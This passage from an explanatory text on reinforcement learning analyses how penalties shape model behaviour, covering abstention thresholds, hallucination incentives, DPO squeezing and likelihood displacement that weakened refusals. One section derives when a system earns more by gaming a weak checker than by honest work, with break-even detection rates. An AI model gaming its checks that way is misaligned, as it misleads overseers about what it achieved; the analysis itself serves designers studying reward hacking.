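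Survival bonuses can also be too large. Suppose the designer gives 0.5 points for every step in the 12-proposal example, and the system can wait for up to 100 steps without proposing anything. Finishing without waiting earns −1 + 6 = 5 points, but waiting for all 100 steps earns 50. A penalty for quitting does not reward delay, but the system could still avoid the penalty by waiting unless running out of time also counted as quitting.

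### When abstaining is best

A system that answers a single question faces a simpler form of the same choice. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $P$ points, and abstention, such as replying "I don't know", earns 0. If the system's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - (1-p)P$ on average. This is above zero if

$$p > \frac{P}{1+P}$$

Answering is better than not answering when the chance of being right is above 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any answer with some chance of being right is better than none.

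In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this last case helps explain why language models keep giving plausible but false answers, known as hallucinations. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under ordinary scoring the guess is worth about 0.003 points and "I don't know" is worth nothing.

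Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of language models. Nine marked each answer as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, used a graded scale, but could still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore score higher on most of these tests than an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. This incentive explains the behaviour of actual models only to the extent that developers train and select them for high scores.

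This harms users because they often cannot tell a guess from knowledge. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how language models express doubt and found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would still often have been misled.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question, by instructing the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds $t$, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points. This formula is the same rule solved for the penalty, and it gives 1, 3 and 9 points for thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Some exams have similarly deducted marks for wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. If the penalty isn't stated, a cautious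 model can be best under one penalty and a bolder model under another. Stating it lets a single model adjust its caution to each question and do well under all of them.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used such rewards in training instead of testing. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, to answer factual questions from the CRAG collection using retrieved documents. Every version gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but the reward for abstaining varied. If abstaining earns $u$, answering is best when $p > (P+u)/(1+P)$, which gives the thresholds below.

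| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

In the second row, where abstentions were penalised as much as wrong answers, abstentions almost disappeared. Penalising wrong answers therefore leads to abstention only if abstaining scores higher than being wrong.

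The other rows follow the thresholds fairly well. When the reward for abstaining rose from −1 to −0.5, the model stopped answering another 15.2% of the questions. The share of right answers fell by 2.6 points, so about 17% of the answers it gave up had been right, as expected if its confidence in them was below 0.25. When the reward rose from 0 to +0.5, about 63% of the answers it gave up had been right, which lies between the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75. The step from −0.5 to 0 fits less well, at about 13% rather than the predicted 25% to 50%. These comparisons are rough because each row comes from a separately trained model and only the net changes are visible.

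Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gave the best truthfulness score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The model trained with that reward scored 37.2, compared with 34.7 for a reward of +0.5, 20.8 for a reward of −1, and 5.3 before training. But abstentions also count as zero in this score. If each abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would come first, with about 51.6 compared with 49.2 for the model trained with 0. The best reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

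Abstention can also reduce the share of right answers. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning, the model trained with a reward of 0 answered 15.0% of the questions correctly and 15.9% incorrectly, while the one trained with −1 answered 26.1% correctly and 73.7% incorrectly.

These thresholds assume a checker that makes no mistakes. With an unreliable checker, an answer is worth giving if the probability that the checker *accepts* it exceeds $P/(1+P)$. Cai and colleagues tested a language-model judge whose errors, with a penalty of 1, lower the required probability of being correct from 0.5 to about 0.33, so some answers become worth giving even though they are probably wrong.

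With a penalty of 9, abstaining is best for every question. An answer then needs a 90% chance of acceptance to be worth giving, but the judge accepts only 83.8% of right answers, so even a system that is certain of its answer should abstain. The same holds for the rule-based checker in that study, which accepted only 89.6% of right answers. A large penalty can therefore make abstaining the best choice for every question unless the checker almost never rejects right answers.

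### When gaming is best

A system may also do best by gaming the rejection signal. Suppose that an accepted output earns a reward of $R$. A gamed output passes the first check, but a second check catches it with probability $d$, and the system then pays a penalty of $P$ instead. Honest work succeeds with probability $s$ and earns nothing when it fails. Gaming has the higher average return if

$$(1-d)R - dP > sR \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad d < \frac{R(1-s)}{R+P}$$

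If $R$ and $P$ are both 1 and honest work succeeds 35% of the time, gaming pays as long as the second check catches less than 32.5% of it. The break-even catch rate depends on the penalty and on how hard the task is:

| Penalty for caught gaming ($R = 1$) | Honest success rate 10% | Honest success rate 35% | Honest success rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 65% | 10% |
| 1 | 45% | 32.5% | 5% |
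| 3 | 22.5% | 16.3% | 2.5% |
| 9 | 9% | 6.5% | 1% |

Gaming is most attractive on tasks that the system usually fails, because honest work earns little reward there. The same check can therefore be strict enough to deter gaming on easy problems but too weak to deter it on hard ones. If the only check accepts every gamed output, as the label-checking program did when models listed labels instead of writing a rule, $d$ is zero and gaming has a higher expected reward than honest work at any honest success rate below 100%.

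The formula also assumes that the penalty falls only on gaming, and many checkers cannot make that distinction. In Le and colleagues' program-writing system, for example, a program that fails a test gets the same score whether the model attempted the task or tried to print the expected results. If honest failures cost $P$ as well, gaming pays when

$$(1-d)R - dP > sR - (1-s)P$$

Moving the terms in $P$ to the other side and dividing by $R + P$ leaves $1 - d > s$. Gaming is now best whenever it passes more often than honest work does, whatever the size of the penalty. In the example with a 35% success rate, the second check would have to catch 65% of gamed outputs, instead of 32.5%, for honest work to do as well as gaming.

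A designer can restore the effect of the penalty by reserving it for outputs that the second check identifies as gamed. But that check can make mistakes too. Suppose it catches 20% of gamed outputs and wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, which lose any reward and incur the penalty. With $R = 1$ and $s = 0.35$, gaming earns $0.8 - 0.2P$ on average and honest work earns $0.3325 - 0.05P$, while abstaining earns 0. Gaming is best if the penalty is below about 3.1, honest work is best between about 3.1 and 6.7, and abstaining is best above about 6.7.

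If the check wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, there is no longer any penalty that makes honest work the best choice. Honest work then earns $0.315 - 0.1P$, which is less than gaming earns for any penalty below 4.85 and less than zero for any penalty above 3.15. The best policy switches from gaming to abstaining when the penalty reaches 4. To make honest work the best choice, the designer would have to improve the check or make the task easier.

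## Where the probability goes when an output is pushed down

When a penalty lowers one output's probability under a softmax policy, a short formula gives how much probability each other output gains or loses. Most of the freed probability goes to outputs that were already likely, whether or not they are correct.

### The effect of a single penalty

With logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$, output $i$ has the softmax probability $\pi_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. The policy gradient uses its logarithm, $z_i - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Differentiating it gives $1-\pi_i$ for the output's own logit and $-\pi_j$ for the logit of any other output $j$. If the checker rejects output $i$, the return is −1 and the step size is $\eta$, the logits therefore change by

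$$\Delta z_i = -\eta\,(1-\pi_i), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\,\pi_j \quad (j \neq i)$$

The penalised logit falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to its output's current probability.

Suppose four outputs have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the checker rejects the second when $\eta$ is 1. The logits change by +0.50, −0.70, +0.15 and +0.05. Raising *e* to these powers gives about 1.65, 0.50, 1.16 and 1.05, and multiplying the original probabilities by these factors gives 0.824, 0.149, 0.174 and 0.053. Dividing by their sum, 1.200, gives the new probabilities, 0.687, 0.124, 0.145 and 0.044.

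The third and fourth outputs lose probability although nobody rejected them and their logits rose. Their logits rose by less than the first output's did, and the division by the total cancelled the gain. The result depends heavily on which output the checker rejects:

| Output penalised | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| First | 0.324 | 0.433 | 0.186 | 0.056 |
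| Second | 0.687 | 0.124 | 0.145 | 0.044 |
| Fourth | 0.579 | 0.285 | 0.122 | 0.014 |

Penalising the most likely output spreads probability over all the alternatives, while penalising the least likely output moves probability from the other outputs to the most likely one. In the second case, the fourth output loses only 0.036 but the first gains 0.079, and more than half of that gain comes from the second and third outputs.

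For very small steps, an unpenalised output $j$ gains probability only if $\pi_i + \pi_j$ exceeds the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.365 here. When the checker rejects the second output, any other output with a probability above 0.065 gains, so the third would gain slightly if $\eta$ were small enough. When it rejects the fourth, the threshold rises to 0.315 and even the second output loses probability.

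All of this holds whether or not the first output is right. If it is right, penalising the second output helps the system. If it is also wrong, the system produces it more often than before, and it remains the most likely output until the checker has rejected it often enough for the next most likely one to overtake it.

### Training on wrong answers alone

Penalties can therefore teach a system a good deal if it already gives right answers a reasonable probability. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training two Alibaba language models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. In each round, the model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, and a program marked each answer right or wrong. One version of each model learned only from its wrong answers, with a return of −1, which Zhu and colleagues call negative-sample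 reinforcement. Another learned only from its right answers, with a return of +1.

They compared both with two standard methods that use all the answers. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) takes the average score of a group of answers to the same question as a baseline and subtracts it from each answer's score. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) instead trains a second network to estimate the baseline.

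The main measure was Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, whereas Pass@k for a large $k$ also depends on how varied the attempts are. A model that always solves one of two problems and never solves the other has a Pass@1 and a Pass@8 of 50%. A model that solves each problem half the time has the same Pass@1, but its Pass@8 is 99.6%.

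Running exactly $k$ attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate. Zhu and colleagues instead collected $n$ answers to each problem, counted the $c$ right ones, and calculated the chance that a random selection of $k$ would include at least one of them:

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

They averaged this over all the problems. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with $n = 256$, on the MATH test problems and two American competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC23.

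| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME, k = 1 | AIME, k = 256 | AMC, k = 1 | AMC, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

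Training only on penalties for wrong answers raised Pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, nearly as much as the 13.1 points from GRPO. The penalised model also solved at least as many problems in 256 attempts as the original model. The model trained only on right answers had similar accuracy in one attempt, but on MATH it fell behind the original model from four attempts onwards. The AIME figures for 256 attempts are weak evidence because the competition has only 30 problems, so the difference between 53.3% and 46.7% is two problems.

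Zhu and colleagues also tracked entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. Entropy stayed close to the original level when the model learned only from wrong answers and fell quickly when it learned only from right ones. With PPO and GRPO, entropy declined more gradually.

The effect of penalties was clearer in Qwen3-4B, which can write out long reasoning before it answers (its thinking mode) or answer without doing so. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with thinking mode off. Training on wrong answers alone brought it to 94.0 at Pass@1 and 98.0 at Pass@64 on MATH, compared with 93.9 and 98.2 for GRPO. The original model scored 94.5 and 97.8 with thinking mode on, so the penalties had recovered an ability it already had. Training on right answers alone did not improve the model, and made its Pass@k on MATH and AMC23 significantly worse.

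The formula explains much of this. The penalty applies to every token of a wrong answer, including ordinary grammar and correct steps. But if the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the penalty lowers its logit by only $0.01\eta$, so the tokens with the highest probability hardly change. The freed probability goes mainly to plausible alternatives. An entropy bonus, a common way of keeping a policy varied, instead makes high-probability tokens less likely and improbable ones more likely, even when the high probabilities are justified.

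It is less obvious why training on right answers alone produces such a different policy. Scoring answers 1 and 0 instead of 0 and −1 adds a constant to every return, which leaves the average policy gradient unchanged. Suppose a model gives each of two right answers a probability of 0.4 and a wrong answer a probability of 0.2. On average, training with either scoring raises the logit of each right answer by $0.08\eta$ per sample and lowers that of the wrong answer by $0.16\eta$.

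The individual updates differ, however. A reward for one right answer raises its logit by $0.6\eta$ and lowers the other right answer's by $0.4\eta$. A penalty for the wrong answer raises both by $0.4\eta$. When wrong answers become rare, the penalties nearly stop, but the rewards continue, each favouring whichever right answer the model sampled. Over many updates, these random changes can leave one right answer with almost all the probability, much as a reward-inaction automaton can settle permanently on one action by chance. Details of the training code, such as making several updates from one batch, may add to the difference.

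Zhu and colleagues report two limits. They worked mainly with Qwen models, which already reason well about mathematics, and performance declined noticeably when training on wrong answers alone continued for hundreds of updates.

### Learning from accepted samples alone

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, at first seem to have found the reverse. They tested a form of screening called RAFT, which trains the model only on its own correct answers. An improved version, RAFT++, adjusts for changes in the policy since it generated the answers and limits the size of each update. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Meta's smaller LLaMA-3.2-3B on problems from a set of about 860,000, with four answers to each. The scores below are average accuracies on three mathematics tests.

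| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Policy gradient with returns of +1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ penalised nothing, yet came within a point of GRPO on both models. It also did better than the plain policy gradient, which weighted rewards and penalties equally. Xiong and colleagues suggest that judging only the final answer may be too coarse for penalties to help much, and that unlearning wrong answers is less stable than learning right ones.

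These results conflict less with Zhu and colleagues' than they appear to. Xiong and colleagues measured average accuracy over 16 attempts, which estimates Pass@1. Training on right answers alone did well on that measure in both studies. It averaged 49.4 across Zhu and colleagues' three tests, the same as GRPO, while training on wrong answers alone averaged 48.9. Penalties showed an advantage only when a model had several attempts to get a problem right, and Xiong and colleagues did not report that measure.

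Both studies also found that entropy collapses without penalties. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 rounds, then slowed as its entropy fell, and GRPO overtook it. When Xiong and colleagues let each update raise a token's probability by a larger factor, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ reached a higher score late in training. Penalties therefore help partly by keeping outputs varied, and a designer can get some of that variety in other ways.

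Studies still disagree about whether to train on problems for which every sampled answer is wrong. Zhu and colleagues included them in penalty-only training, and it still worked. But when Xiong and colleagues tested plain policy-gradient training on the LLaMA model, removing these problems helped more than any other change they tried. They conclude that GRPO outperforms the plain method mostly because it automatically ignores such problems.

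They suspect that the penalties on these problems are noisy and misleading, which fits the formula. If the right answer has a probability of 0.005, penalties raise its logit by about $0.005\eta$ per sample on average, while a single penalty can shift the logits of common wrong answers by more than half of $\eta$. Most of the probability then moves from one wrong answer to another. This would affect a model less if it already solved most problems at least some of the time, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did on MATH. But neither study repeated the other's test on its own model and problems, so this explanation is unproven.

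### Penalising outputs that the model would rarely produce

Well before these experiments, in 2019, Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training to stop language models from repeating themselves. The method trains a model to predict human text and also penalises it for giving high probability to words that have already appeared. The penalty is $-\log(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the probability of the unwanted token. It lowers that token's logit by $\eta\pi$, so its effect fades as the token becomes rare. At a probability of 0.01, it lowers the logit by $0.01\eta$, while the policy-gradient penalty lowers it by $0.99\eta$ and stays at nearly full strength however rare the output becomes.

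This matters little when a model learns from its own samples, because an output with a probability of 1% appears only about once in a hundred samples and so is rarely rejected. It matters much more when the rejected outputs come from a fixed collection that training goes through repeatedly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method published in 2023, often works in this way. It needs pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$), and a reference model, usually a copy of the model before this training. It adjusts the model to reduce the loss

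$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the reference model limits changes. Each update rewards $y^+$ and penalises $y^-$, and both effects shrink as the model learns to separate the two.

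The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even when the model becomes less likely to give the preferred response. For example, if that response becomes half as likely and the rejected one a twentieth as likely, the gap widens and the loss falls.

Ren and Sutherland (2024) prove in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that, for a single softmax choice, penalising an output always lowers its probability and always raises that of whichever other output was most likely before the update. They call this the squeezing effect. Other outputs tend to gain probability if they were already likely and lose it if they were not. The effect tends to be stronger when the policy already concentrates its probability on a few outputs, and stronger still when the penalised output was unlikely to begin with.

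A policy with probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 combines the last two conditions. If $\eta$ is 1 and the penalty falls on the fourth output, the new probabilities are about 0.957, 0.028, 0.013 and 0.002. The penalised output loses less than one percentage point, while the second and third outputs, which the checker never evaluated, each lose more than half of their probability.

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in practice by running DPO on small language models with 5,000 pairs from each of two public collections. At intervals they measured the probability the model assigned to various responses to 500 of the prompts, including the preferred and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, and unrelated sentences. Eventually all of these became less probable, even the preferred responses.

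The lost probability had gone to the model's most likely tokens. Ren and Sutherland built a response by choosing the most likely token at every position, given the text of the preferred response up to that point. Over eight passes through the data, the average log-probability of this response rose from −113 to −63. In ordinary training on the preferred responses alone, the log-probability of those responses had risen only from −130 to −90. A response made of the most likely tokens is not necessarily a good one, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that the effect could explain why models sometimes start repeating phrases after this kind of training, even though Welleck and colleagues had used another form of the penalty to reduce repetition.

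DPO's updates shrink once the model separates the preferred response from the rejected one, which should limit the damage from rejected responses that are already improbable. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, argues that the updates often don't shrink enough. For an obviously bad response, the loss is small but the penalty can remain disproportionately large, and this is when squeezing occurs. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the same kind of update appears in GRPO and in machine unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a model.

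DPO's penalty on rejected responses may still be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's updates into learning from preferred responses and learning from rejected ones. On material like the training data, most of the effect came from the preferred responses, and the rejected ones had no clear effect on the final result. On unfamiliar material, learning from rejected responses had an effect later in training, which may help explain why DPO generalises better than training on good examples alone.

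### When the preferred response loses as well

The calculations so far assume that each logit can move independently. In a language model, however, the logits come from shared parameters, so penalising one response can also lower the probability of a similar one.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when a preferred response becomes less probable even though the loss is falling. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. They showed that it can happen in a very simple setting by training models with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each response was a single token. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little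 as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the displacement was benign because the tokens that gained most were variants such as "yes".

The cause is how the model calculates logits. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and each token in its vocabulary as another list. A token's logit is the inner product of the two lists, found by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. A DPO update on a single-token pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list, so whatever the two lists have in common cancels out.

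In a simplified case, each token has two numbers, the first for disagreement and the second for plainness, with "No" at (1, 0.5), "Never" at (1.2, −0.5) and "Yes" at (−1, 0.5). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.2, 1), which points towards plainness and slightly away from disagreement. A step of size 1 in that direction changes the logits by +0.3 for "No", −0.74 for "Never" and +0.7 for "Yes". Starting probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10 become about 0.84, 0.02 and 0.15. The probability of "No" relative to "Never" has increased, as intended, but "Yes" has also become more likely.

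For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts displacement, the centered hidden embedding similarity. If $H^+$ is the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over all the positions in the preferred response, and $H^-$ is the same for the rejected one, the score is

$$\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

The first term is the inner product of the two sums and grows when the model represents the responses similarly. The second is the inner product of $H^+$ with itself. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a public collection by this score, trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and found that groups with higher scores always caused larger falls in the probability of the preferred responses. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement, so the model can represent two responses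 similarly even when their wording differs.

Their most serious result concerns safety training. They tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, refuse more of them. For each unsafe prompt, the model wrote two responses, and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal ranked above a non-refusal, and when both responses were of the same type, a separate reward model ranked them. Because the models usually refused, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

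After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts. The training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness does not explain the falls. In most pairs, DPO had penalised one refusal in favour of another, and probability moved from refusals in general towards compliance.

The models wrote these rejected responses themselves, so they were not the improbable outputs that Ren and Sutherland warn about. Training on a model's own samples reduces one cause of unwanted shifts in probability, but it does not reduce the shifts caused by similarity between the preferred and rejected responses.

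### Weighting and selecting penalties

One remedy is to change the weight of penalties relative to rewards. Zhu and colleagues multiplied the reward for right answers by 0.1 and left the penalty for wrong ones at full strength. On MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B then scored 76.6 at Pass@1, the same as with PPO, and 96.7 at Pass@256, almost the same as the original model. Performance had declined in long training with penalties alone, but it did not decline with this weighting.

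Weighting penalties ten times as heavily as rewards reverses the practice of the early designers, who gave penalties the smaller weight. Heavy penalties are less likely to disrupt established preferences under the softmax rule, because a penalty and a reward have equally small effects on a strongly preferred output. Under the associative reward-penalty rule, a full-sized penalty on such an output had a far larger effect than a reward. The mathematics checker also seldom rejects an answer without reason, compared with the environments in the early work. With a less reliable checker, the tenfold weighting might not work as well.

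Ren and Sutherland's remedy was to train the model, before DPO, to imitate the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones. This made the rejected responses more probable, so penalising them squeezed the other outputs less. ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's responses to those of a normally prepared model 47% of the time before DPO and 69% after four passes of it. With Anthropic's Claude as the judge, the figure rose from 47% to 60%.

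Razin and colleagues removed the harmful pairs instead. When they kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-corrected similarity scores, DPO raised refusal rates rather than lowering them. Keeping the full dataset and adding ordinary training on the preferred responses also prevented the fall, but produced a smaller improvement. However, filtering discards most of the data. It still worked when they kept 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

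A finer method keeps the rejected answer but penalises only parts of it. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for displacement in GRPO, where the model always learns from its own recent samples. For each question, they started from the same model, made one update, and measured how much the log-probability of the right answers changed. Some right answers barely gained, and others became less probable. When Deng and colleagues removed the penalties and repeated the update, many of these answers gained several times as much.

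The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. Some contained mostly sound reasoning, and others reached the correct result but gave it in the wrong format. Penalising the whole answer also penalised the steps it shared with right answers.

GRPO's final rescaling adds to the problem on questions the model usually gets right, because it penalises the rare wrong answers to them most heavily. It divides each score by the standard deviation of the group, so if a share $p$ of the answers is right, each wrong one receives $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. In a group of eight, a single wrong answer gets about −2.65, but if seven are wrong, each gets about −0.38.

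Deng and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without penalties gave an average score 1.3% lower than GRPO's, so they kept the penalties but made some of them smaller. They used the model's hidden embeddings to estimate how closely each token of a wrong answer resembled the tokens of right answers to the same question, then reduced the penalty on the tokens where it was most likely to harm those right answers. They report that this improved on GRPO for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

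Di, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* that the best negative examples are wrong answers that look convincing. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to produce such answers, with extra reward for well-organised reasoning and a penalty for broken formatting, which would have been an easy way to be marked wrong. In one example, their reward model gave one of these answers +3.34, a correct solution +3.21 and an ordinary wrong answer −3.13.

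They then used these answers as the rejected responses in DPO, on three models already trained with reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on seven tests was 2.03% better than after reinforcement learning alone. Of the kinds of negative example they tried, only the convincing errors improved all three models. The improvement was small, and the method requires training two additional models to produce the examples.

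This agrees with the warning about obviously bad responses in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, but it seems to conflict with Deng and colleagues' finding that nearly correct answers do the most damage when penalised. However, Deng and colleagues tracked the probability of particular right answers through one update, while Di and colleagues compared test scores after full training. A model can become more accurate even if some right answers become less probable. A convincing error may show the model exactly where a solution goes wrong, but a uniform penalty also falls on every correct step before that point. Penalising only the faulty step of a convincing error might keep the benefit without the damage, though neither study tested this.

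## How penalties suppress outputs that were never rejected

A penalty can also change what a system does in situations the checker has never examined. In MENACE, taking a bead from one matchbox left the others unchanged. In a neural network, the parameters are shared, so an update that makes an output less likely in one situation also changes its probability in others, which can include situations where that output would be the right choice.

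Suppose that a network computes the logit of output $a$ in situation $s$ as the inner product of its features for that situation, $\phi(s)$, and the output's weights, $w_a$. Penalising $a$ in situation $s$ subtracts a multiple of $\phi(s)$ from $w_a$. This lowers the logit of $a$ in another situation $s'$ by the same multiple of the inner product of $\phi(s')$ and $\phi(s)$. If the features are (1, 0) in the first situation and (0.8, 0.6) in the second, a penalty that lowers the logit by 1 in the first lowers it by 0.8 in the second. If the second situation's features were (0, 1), its logit would not change. The penalty therefore suppresses $a$ most in situations that the network represents similarly to $s$.

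### Masking compared with penalties

Huang and Ontañón's experiments with a strategy game show how much a penalty can suppress. A worker earns 1 point for harvesting a resource and another for bringing it back to base. Each command names a unit, a type of action and details such as a direction, and the game discards invalid commands. They trained policies with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each invalid command, and compared them with policies whose mask let them select or attack only valid units. Every figure below is an average over four training runs of 500,000 steps. The last column gives the masked policies' return when they played without the mask.

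| Map | No penalty | −0.01 | −0.1 | −1 | Masking | Mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 30.25 | 40.00 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 40.00 | 33.53 |
| 10×10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 40.00 | 25.93 |
| 16×16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 40.00 | 17.32 |
| 24×24 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 40.00 | 17.37 |

These returns evidently exclude the penalties. On the largest map, policies trained with a penalty of 1 still selected an invalid unit about 50 times per game, yet their average return is 0 rather than −50.

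On the 4×4 map, a penalty of 0.01 did as well as masking. A penalty of 1 eliminated invalid selections completely, but the policies also stopped harvesting. Only the size of the penalty differs between these runs, so the comparison isolates it as the cause, although four runs are few. (An average of exactly 30 for the penalty of 0.1 would fit three successful runs and one complete failure.)

Harvesting was still the best policy under this reward and would have earned 40 points without any penalties. The policies failed to learn it because early attempts at harvesting usually go wrong. Suppose a worker stands next to one resource and picks one of the four directions at random. With a penalty of 1, an attempt to harvest earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 points on average, while telling the worker to do nothing earns 0. With a penalty of 0.1 the attempt is worth +0.175, and with 0.01 it is worth about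 +0.24. The largest penalty therefore makes the policy try to harvest less often before it has learned the right direction, and a policy that rarely tries has little chance to learn it. Huang and Ontañón also attribute the failure to the penalty discouraging exploration.

The penalty is also imprecise because it applies to the whole command. If the policy combines an empty square with "harvest", the update makes both less likely, although only the square was wrong. Over many commands, these effects on the action types largely cancel because every type gets combined with empty squares, but they make learning noisier.

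The results on the larger maps are weaker evidence against penalties, because policies trained without any penalty failed there too. The main difficulty was finding a reward. Usually only two units could take commands, so a randomly chosen square contained one 12.5% of the time on the 4×4 map but only about 0.35% of the time on the 24×24 map. On the three larger maps, policies without a mask received their first reward after 0.4% to 3.4% of training, compared with 0.05% to 0.08% for masked policies. The masked policy chose between the same few units on every map. It could still send a worker in the wrong direction, but this only wasted time.

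Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, found a similar advantage for masking when scheduling 15 jobs on 15 factory machines. Rewards rose steadily with masking, but fluctuated and ended lower without it. However, their unmasked version did not penalise invalid choices and instead replaced each one with a random valid choice. They avoided penalties partly because these would have lowered the score used to compare the two versions. They also argue that penalties shift learning away from good scheduling and towards learning which actions are valid.

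### Actions suppressed before they are needed

Rare actions are particularly vulnerable to suppression. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a corridor that leads to a staircase. The system must walk right to the staircase and then choose "descend", which is invalid everywhere else. Early in training it sees only the corridor, where walking right does better than descending, so each update makes "descend" less likely. Because the network represents the staircase and the corridor in partly the same way, "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase before the system has ever reached it. Zabounidis and colleagues call this valid action suppression.

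They prove a limit on the probability of such an action, assuming that all $n$ actions start out equally likely, that the features stay fixed and that the logits are inner products as described above. Let $s^*$ be the situation where action $a$ first becomes valid. At training step $\tau$, its logit there falls by

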